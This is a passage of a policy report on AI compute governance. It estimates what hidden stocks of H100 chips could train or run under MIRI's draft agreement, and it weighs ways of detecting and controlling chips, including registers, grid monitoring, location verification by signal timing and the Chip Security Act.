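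The limit of 16 H100e is a compromise. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A much higher limit would let people do forbidden training on unregistered chips in a reasonable time. A lower one would force governments to search for smaller clusters, although Scher and colleagues would accept a limit of eight if necessary.

### What a hidden stock could train

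An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that its owner gets half of that in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
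| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

All the times in the table would be about two and a half times as long with the slower 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform the GPT-5 total in about 77 days. OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, could have done so in 11 hours. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the newest models have presumably taken more operations to train. A secret project with 10,000 H100s would fall far behind today's leading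 developers, but under an agreement those developers would have stopped, leaving the project with no legal competitor.

How much a hidden stock matters also depends on where governments set the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the compute used in a training run at a specific figure. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations is the strictest, one proposal sets 10²⁵, and two set 10²⁷. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit in just over a day but would need more than three years to pass 10²⁷. The looser limits are much easier to enforce, but they would allow models larger than GPT-5.

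### Why scattered chips are worth less

The table assumes that all the chips work together in one cluster. Someone who bought 10,000 H100s a few servers at a time would still have to build that cluster, which takes more than chips.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what a large hidden training run would need. One reference design for 8,192 GPUs has 292 network switches. Copper cables between racks work over about three metres and the usual optical cables work over about fifty, so the machines have to stand close together. The machines also need frequent repair. Meta's Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, counting faults of every kind, and technicians often fix network faults by hand, by unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich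 state could train a leading model in sealed capsules on the seabed, and that such a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised factory.

Electricity is another obstacle to running hidden chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, the same as 20 American households. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would draw 16 megawatts, the same as 13,000 households.

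Without a shared site, the same chips form 625 separate clusters of 16, each of which would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. This protection is weakening because researchers are learning to train one model across distant sites. Rahman considers such training a severe challenge to any limit based on cluster size, and recommends chip tracking, memory limits and encouragement for whistleblowers.

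### Running and modifying existing models

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that someone who already has a finished model may need only a few chips. The largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered is two H100 servers, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total and so could run such a model. A stock of 10,000 H100s could run about 625 copies, even if each copy ran in a different place.

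Scher and colleagues accept this for the models of 2025, which they did not consider dangerous enough to ban. The danger would come from a more capable model that somebody stole or released. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, so a secret copy could outlast the agreement. Governments would then have to control clusters of only a few chips, which is far harder than controlling training.

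Modifying a model takes more computing power than running it, but much less than training a new one. Scher and colleagues justify the 16-chip limit mainly on the grounds that 16 chips would take two years to do a forbidden amount of training from scratch. But 16 H100s would reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, 10²³ operations, in about 73 days.

### How many chips would escape

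In a post for MIRI, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would stay outside the monitoring, including chips that people had hidden beforehand and gaming cards that they had pooled. Scher says that nobody knows the true figure. The range equals 0.05% to 2.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is twice the top of Scher's range, but it includes any chip missing from public records. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners have never published their purchases.

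The other figure, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, is also above Scher's range. These chips are hidden from American officials, but Chinese officials can inspect the data centres and their electricity bills, so Beijing could probably find and declare a large share of them if it joined an agreement in good faith. Without that cooperation, Scher's upper figure would look too low.

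The total number of hidden chips means little without information on how they are distributed. At Parshall's rate, 500,000 H100s in one place would draw 800 megawatts, which nobody could conceal. A hidden stock of that size would have to be split into many small lots, useful mainly for running models. For training, 10,000 chips in one undiscovered building would be more dangerous than several hundred thousand in scattered pairs of servers.

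New production would shrink the hidden stock's share of the world total but would not reduce this danger. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not just their share. A forbidden training run takes the same number of operations however many chips exist elsewhere, and no one could legally use the monitored chips to compete with it.

### Could drug cartels buy the idle chips?

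A reader of Scher's post objected that a ban would leave many chips without a legal use. The reader argued that Latin American drug cartels, which have plenty of money and an interest in unusual technology, could buy the idle chips, hire AI researchers who no longer had legal work, and try to build a superintelligence after everyone else had stopped.

Scher replied that owners could still run existing models on the chips under monitoring, so the chips would not be idle. Governments would also act against chip smuggling much as they do against the spread of nuclear weapons. Few people know how to build a leading model, and Scher expects social pressure to keep most of them from working for a cartel. Hidden chips would also gradually break, according to the post.

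The point about legal uses is convincing for declared chips. Before any agreement, a year's rent for an H100 came to about 65% of its second-hand price. Even if the end of large training runs halved that rent, an owner with inspectors checking serial numbers would have little reason to sell to criminals. But some monitored chips might sit idle under guard and earn nothing for a time, because the draft requires owners to switch chips off wherever inspectors cannot verify their use. Scher and colleagues expect that, with present technology, chips would have to be off unless inspectors stayed on site.

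Smuggled chips are a bigger problem for the reply. Their owners could not rent them out openly without revealing how they got them, so they would have to confess, keep the chips hidden or sell them to someone who did not ask questions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments offer to buy chips, including broken ones. This would probably bring in more smuggled chips if governments also promised not to prosecute.

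Cost would not stop a large cartel from buying 10,000 H100s. At the second-hand price of about $18,500 each in March 2026, the chips would cost about $185 million, not counting the network and the building. The cartel might be able to pay even several times that price.

The scarcity of expertise is a better safeguard, though a weaker one than the small number of experts suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, who ran an Amazon research lab, put the number of people worth trusting with a very large computing budget at under 150. These figures are for people who advance the field. Copying a published method takes less skill, and AI systems can now help with much of the work.

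Computing centres report that only a few per cent of chips fail each year, so wear would shrink a hidden stock very little in the first years. The cartel's greatest difficulty would be running the cluster. It would need 16 megawatts of electricity, a large cooling plant and technicians on call day and night, without anyone informing the authorities. A cartel is therefore much more likely to trade in chips, or to run a stolen model on a few servers, than to train a new one.

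A country outside the agreement could provide the electricity, buildings and protection that a cartel lacks. Another MIRI post predicts that such countries' stocks would shrink as chips break and the coalition refuses to sell them more, while access to the coalition's computing power would give them a reason to join. The post acknowledges that researchers might move to these countries and find ways to do the same training with fewer chips. It concludes that countries with very large numbers of chips must be members from the beginning. Any country that stayed out would be an obvious customer for a trader with hidden servers, and a shortage of new chips there would raise the price.

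### Does advance warning encourage hiding?

MIRI's draft agreement would take effect in stages, beginning with voluntary disclosure between the United States and China. Once the binding limits applied, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing the smallest clusters under monitoring would take up to two years, even though the draft's text gives governments only 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit. Inspectors would cover most of the world's AI computing power almost at once, because a few large sites hold most of it.

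Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with the largest clusters first could give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The years of negotiation beforehand would be a greater problem, because companies would have time to stockpile chips, and Barnett warns that states may do so too. At the growth rate since 2024, about 83 million H100e would come onto the market in 2027. If only 0.6% of them disappeared during a year of talks, the loss would equal the top of Scher's range.

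But the same period would give governments time to register chips. A chip already registered by serial number and location is hard to hide later, because inspectors would notice that it was missing. Barnett recommends that governments start identifying stocks of chips now, before anyone has agreed on limits, and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres. A long negotiation does much less harm if governments register chips before they announce limits, because otherwise hoarders know how long they have to hide unregistered chips.

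Registering chips works better with companies than with governments. A company that hid its chips would lose the income from renting them out and would have to trust its staff to keep quiet. A government would lose less, could order people to keep the secret, and would compile its country's register itself. Other countries would have to check that register against the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, which would not show where smuggled chips had ended up.

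### Finding small clusters

Studies from 2026 consistently show that large sites are easy to find but small ones are not. Koopmanschap and Barten put the dividing line at about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts before cooling. A data centre of that size has rows of cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. One program that detects data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container.

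These results apply to data centres that nobody tried to disguise. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think governments could be fully confident that there are no hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They conclude that if the permitted cluster size had to be lowered, finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would remain more reliable.

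Parshall is more optimistic, at least for clusters within a country that wants to find them. AI chips in a training run draw nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed, so even a site with 16 H100s would stand out if it had its own electricity connection. Utilities have found smaller loads. In British Columbia, BC Hydro searched for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, at about 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate, and cut the theft by more than 80%. The growers were easier to find in one respect, because stolen power leaves a gap between what the utility supplies and what it bills, and an AI cluster that paid for its electricity would leave no such gap.

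A small cluster inside a larger business is harder to see, and inspectors would have to visit in person. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 H100s. If inspectors visit a random share *f* of them and *k* contain a hidden cluster, the chance of missing every one is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 130 clusters of that size. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they visited 2.3% of the sites over those two years, which is fewer than 3,000 visits a year. By comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

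Smaller training runs would require more inspections because they need fewer clusters. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to visit about 24,000 sites a year for the same chance of success. Parshall's worst case is about 40,000 visits, more than the safety agency makes. By the same method, two clusters would be enough for the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft forbids, and inspectors would have to visit 78% of all sites. Random visits could not enforce that limit, so enforcement would have to depend on sales records, informants and the tracking of new chips.

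Parshall also assumes that an inspector always recognises a cluster, and leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. More importantly, the method requires accurate data from the power grid. It could help the United States find a secret project run by an American company, but it would be much less useful against a government that was hiding its own chips and controlled the electricity records.

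Even if the chips' electricity use goes unnoticed, people may give them away. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 H100s needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 such groups would keep one or two people busy full-time. Electricians, internet providers and staff at the host businesses might also notice the equipment, and any of them could report it.

### Falling compute needs

The risk in all these calculations grows as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, 16 H100s could do next year what 48 can do today. To keep the same level of safety, governments would have to lower the permitted cluster size from 16 H100e to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

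GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An equally capable model would fall within the draft's limit of 10²⁴ once training methods had become 66 times as efficient. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes ln 66 ÷ ln *r* years, which is 3.8 years at a factor of 3 and one year at a factor of 60. With estimates that far apart, governments have little idea how long a hidden stock of chips would stay harmless.

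The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Rahman's model, as Parshall reports it, assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under such an agreement. At that pace, it would take about ten years before a model at GPT-5's level could be trained within the limit.

Controls on chips would only partly slow this research. Scher cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Researchers could make many discoveries on unregistered machines, although they would often need larger tests to confirm them. The draft would make such tests difficult on monitored chips, because inspectors would check the methods used in any run above 10²² operations.

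A hidden stock would avoid that check. With 10,000 H100s, a secret project could run about 85 experiments a day, each using 10²² operations. The chips could be scattered in groups of 16, since each group can finish one experiment in a week. A stock built up in small lots may therefore be more practical for research than for one enormous training run.

Better training methods would also more than offset the wear that Scher expects to reduce the hidden stock. If each year 5% of the chips broke and training efficiency improved by 50%, the remaining chips could do the equivalent of about 43% more training each year (0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425).

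## Measures that find hidden chips or make them worthless

Governments can search for hidden chips, make them hard to use or sell, or make it harder to divert new ones. Most current spending goes toward preventing new diversion, which does little about chips that smugglers already have.

| Measure | What it mainly acts on | Does it reach chips already sold? | Does it reach chips in storage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
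| Buyer checks and export licences | New diversion | No | No |
| More agents and inspectors | New diversion | Partly | Yes, if they find the warehouse |
| Register of owners | Hidden stock | Only if somebody reports them | Yes |
| Audits and return requests | Hidden stock | Yes, if they are on a register | Yes |
| Rewards, amnesty and buyback | Hidden stock | Yes | Yes |
| Location verification | Later use | Only if the owner installs the software | No |
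| Licence that expires | Later sale and use | No | Yes, if the chip has the feature |

### Buyer checks and enforcement staff

Under BIS guidance, a seller who notices a warning sign, such as an order far too large for the buyer's business, must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. But Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what later buyers do unless they knew that somebody planned to divert the chips. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich on a business in which it never had to know where its chips ended up.

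In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that sellers search company filings for hidden links between a buyer and restricted firms. This works before a sale but cannot show where the chips go afterwards. They also suggest following a random sample of chips through the shipping papers, though they rate its effectiveness as low. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, so nobody could follow every sale.

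BIS has few people for this work. In June 2025 it had only 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Its budget for 2026 was $235 million, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The request includes $151.9 million to hire 290 special agents and to raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, as Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

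The $151.9 million would buy about 50 B300 servers at the late-November asking price in Shenzhen. The new staff would also have to cover every other controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is plausible when the offender is a large company with American assets, but BIS could collect little from a shell company in Malaysia.

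American authorities also target individual shipments and companies. They have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American technology, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. By then the department had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years.

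### Registers, audits and return requests

An inspector needs a record of where a chip should be to notice that it is missing. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. The register would ideally include resales between foreign companies, but many of those companies and their governments might not cooperate. Some foreign data centres already keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year in return for easier access to chips.

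Chips already sold are the hardest to trace, because a manufacturer's records may stop at the first or second buyer and owners of smuggled chips have no reason to come forward. BIS could still start with the manufacturers' lists of serial numbers and cross off each chip that a known owner declares. Many of the remaining chips would be unaccounted for for innocent reasons, such as scrapped hardware or lost paperwork. The list would not show where the hidden chips are, and a dealer in Shenzhen would have no reason to consult it, but lawful buyers could check it before a purchase, much as they check whether a used car is stolen.

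*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments track resales of H100s and require large computing companies to report where their data centres are. It also suggests tax incentives for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres, which would leave inspectors with fewer places to visit.

On-site inspections are among the most effective checks, but they take a lot of staff time. After the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether machines work instead of trusting the labels. Inspections by live video are cheaper but less reliable. Both methods cover only the places inspectors know about. Routine visits to declared nuclear sites failed to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later began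 using a much wider range of information about each country.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. Unlike a check over the internet, this works for chips that are in storage and not connected to anything.

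A fairly small sample is enough to catch a large diversion. Suppose a data centre claims to have 1,000 chips but has sent 100 of them to China. If BIS asks to see 20 at random, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one will be missing. If only 10 chips had been diverted, the chance would be under 20%.

Avellar and Grunewald say the requests would add little to the normal work of replacing faulty chips, but that depends on how many chips are sampled. At the failure rate they cite, about 0.45% a year, this data centre of 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year anyway. Returning 20 would be several times that number, though still only 2% of its chips.

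### Rewards, amnesty and buyback

People who help hide chips often earn little compared with what the chips are worth. Zhou, the middleman in Shenzhen, expected a fee of about $5,000 per server. A reward of 10% of a B300 server's American price would be about $55,000, eleven times his fee.

Rewards work especially well against hoarders, because the secret has to be kept for as long as the chips are in storage. Suppose five people know about a warehouse and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 23% in the first year and 54% over three years. If the smuggler in the earlier example already faced a 15% yearly risk of seizure, these informants would raise it to about 34%. The price would then have to rise by 79% a year, instead of 39%, for holding the chips to be profitable. A report to the American authorities would not lead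 to a seizure inside China, so rewards matter mainly in countries such as Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore.

A government buyback could remove some of the chips that owners cannot lawfully use. Buying the 4,000 or so B300s from the earlier example, in servers offered for sale after the November rule, would cost about $275 million at the American price, more than BIS's whole budget for 2026. The government could recover much of that by selling or renting the chips to American customers. But if it paid above the market price, traders would buy chips just to sell them to the government.

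Buying back all the smuggled chips in China would be far too expensive. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $110 billion at $3 million per B300 server. An amnesty costs much less because it offers freedom from prosecution instead of money. It would appeal most to owners outside China who could then rent out their chips openly. But a government that offered amnesties regularly would give smugglers a reason to hide chips and wait for the next one.

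### How location verification works

Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key with which they can prove their identity. A check would go like this:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
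3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. BIS, or whoever runs the system, compares the result with the chip's registered location and investigates if the two do not fit.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes some time to sign its reply.

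Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back. A chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. For chips in Thailand, the limit would have to be about 5 milliseconds, because the Chinese province of Yunnan begins only about 800 kilometres from Bangkok. A slow response does not show where the chip is, since either distance or a busy network could cause the delay. A useful system therefore needs many servers near the places where diversion is most likely.

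Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Timing also reveals less about the owner, because it shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing.

### What it costs and what it misses

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged each method by whether outsiders can verify its results and whether it is accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections passed. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips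 per dollar than timed signals in any of them. This is a strong result, but the simulation covers only situations its designers thought of.

CSET concludes that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Avellar and Grunewald put the software development at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure would buy only about four B300 servers in Shenzhen. Staff to follow up the alerts would probably cost more than the system's servers.

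CSET also warns that the method has serious shortcomings, and thinks policymakers have given them too little attention. Capable smugglers may be able to evade a check, so CSET treats a result as a lead for inspectors rather than as proof. It recommends that BIS let companies try different methods at first, and that an independent, BIS-certified operator run the servers. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip belongs, even after several resales.

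For hoarding, the most important limit is that a chip must be switched on and connected to respond, so the system can't detect chips in crates or in transit. It would detect a diverted chip only when somebody starts using it on a network the servers can reach, which may be years after it disappeared.

A chip's failure to respond would be a poor warning sign for BIS, because too many lawfully owned chips don't respond either. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, and a hoard of 60,000 would have been about 1% of them. Requiring every exported chip to respond within a year of sale would narrow the search. Most lawful owners would have installed their chips by then, and inspectors could visit the remaining owners.

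### Chips that need a renewed licence

A chip could also need a digital licence to keep working. The manufacturer would issue the licence for, say, six months, and the chip would shut down or slow down when the licence expired. To renew it, the owner would have to show that the chip was in a permitted place. No law requires this today, and Nvidia opposes what it calls kill switches.

Such a licence would remove the reason to hoard, because the buyer of a stored chip could not count on being able to use it. The smuggler in the earlier example needed the price to rise by 39% to justify holding a chip for a year. With a 50% chance that the manufacturer will refuse to renew the licence, the smuggler would need a rise of 177%. If the chance of refusal is above 72%, even a guaranteed fivefold price rise would not be enough. Lawful owners would lose almost nothing, because they could renew.

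The drawbacks affect lawful customers. A hospital or a bank would depend on the manufacturer's licence servers, and foreign governments would worry that Washington might switch off their data centres during a dispute. Some buyers would choose Chinese chips to avoid that risk. A fault in the licensing system could also stop many chips at once.

Licences also don't restrict chips that lack the feature. Buyers would know this in advance and try to get older chips before the change, as Americans bought large gun magazines before the 1994 ban. These older chips would soon matter little if production kept growing, but they would still matter if production stopped, which is also when a hoard would be most valuable.

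### The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, first described a plan of this kind in 2025. His plan might also have stopped chips from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. The bill that followed leaves this out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill's text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips by location. The bill therefore concerns finding chips and would not create expiring licences.

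The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists about four kinds of "chip security mechanism", including timed signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site, and requires only one of them. Rehman reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose which one, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* expects companies to choose.

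The deadlines in the March version run from the day the bill becomes law:

- Within one year, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism on exported chips. The 2025 version allowed 180 days.
- Also within one year, it must make companies report any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that it has not gone to a forbidden destination.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them, so they could arrive as late as four years after the law.

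The department is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory. That change would do more against hoarding than any other in the bill, because nobody can notice that a stored chip is missing unless someone recorded it.

If 28% of the roughly 83 million H100e expected in 2027 goes abroad, as in the past, about 23 million could leave the United States or its suppliers' factories in the year before the requirement begins. Many of those chips could receive a software update later, but anyone hiding chips will not install it.

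Rehman's main objection is to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming has time to prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman has no legal background and admits that the word doesn't rule out surprise visits. The Commerce Department could require them under the same text. But a company that preferred predictable audits could cite the word to argue against surprise visits, and Congress could prevent that argument by adding "unannounced".

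In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that when he raised the subject with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

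Other evidence supports Foster. Researchers have built a simple version that works on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own for Blackwell chips. Google already tracks the chips in its data centres, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. It is fairer to call such a system untested than infeasible, because nobody has yet run one across thousands of owners who may not want to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it, since a forbidden customer can use a server that is legitimately in Singapore.

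On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. It includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the legislation would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). He said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. They may also have changed the Chip Security Act since March.

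None of this was law on 9 December. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill that day. Both chambers still had to vote, and the House could do so within the week.

The AI OVERWATCH Act could slightly help hoarders, because a role for Congress would make it less likely that a president suddenly allows legal sales.

### Tighter supply makes smuggled chips more valuable

Any measure that keeps new chips out of China raises the value of those already there. A stock of 100 B300 servers in Shenzhen was worth around $90 million at April's quotes and $300 million at late November's. American agents cannot seize those servers, so stricter enforcement outside China raises the price their owner can get at no extra risk.

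Higher prices also let smugglers lose more servers and still break even. At April's price of roughly $900,000 per B300 server, a smuggler had to get 61% of them through to recover the factory price of about $550,000 each. At $3 million, 18% is enough, leaving aside transport, bribes and the chance of prison. So enforcement has to improve just to keep smuggling as unattractive as it was.

Enforcement can still limit how much computing power Chinese companies buy, which is the purpose of the controls. A company with $300 million to spend could buy about 330 servers in April and only 100 in late November. But the money goes to smugglers, and some of them may use it to build up stock.

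Whether they would do so under the 18-month Blackwell ban depends on what they expect to happen when it ends. The smuggler in the earlier example would need the price to rise about 63% over 18 months to justify waiting. A known end date also gives holders a reason to sell before it, in case legal sales then begin, unless they expect Congress to renew the ban.

### Selling more chips legally

Jensen Huang and others would prefer to sell China more chips. Legal supply would lower the black-market price and the value of any hoard. The effect could be large, because *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

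Legal sales would also give China far more computing power than smugglers do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the January 2026 rule would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, enough to increase the total AI computing power it had at the end of 2025 by about half. American officials could do little to check who used the chips once they arrived. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the United States would lose more computing power than China gained. If the supply of high-bandwidth memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together do 1.7 times as much computing. The loss would be smaller if memory makers could expand production.

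Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates how far ahead of China each policy would keep the United States in computing power. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
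| More legal access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls with strong enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the larger lead in every column. But supporters of legal sales argue that controls push China to build its own chips faster. If they are right, strict controls with fast Chinese growth should be compared with legal access and slow growth. Both give a fivefold lead in 2030, but strict controls would still give a much larger lead in the years before.

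How much those years matter depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect it to give the leading country a decisive advantage soon, perhaps within months. They also have to assume that the United States can stop most smuggling and that China's factories won't catch up first. Huang regards self-improvement as a normal part of AI development. His side has to assume that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them, and that Beijing will let them, though the H200s in Hong Kong are evidence that it won't.

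Rhodium Group says both policies require much better enforcement, since neither limits nor paid access will have much effect if buyers can get the same chips from smugglers. It expects Washington to settle on an inconsistent mixture of the two. Anyone holding chips could then still see either a shortage or a sudden fall in price.
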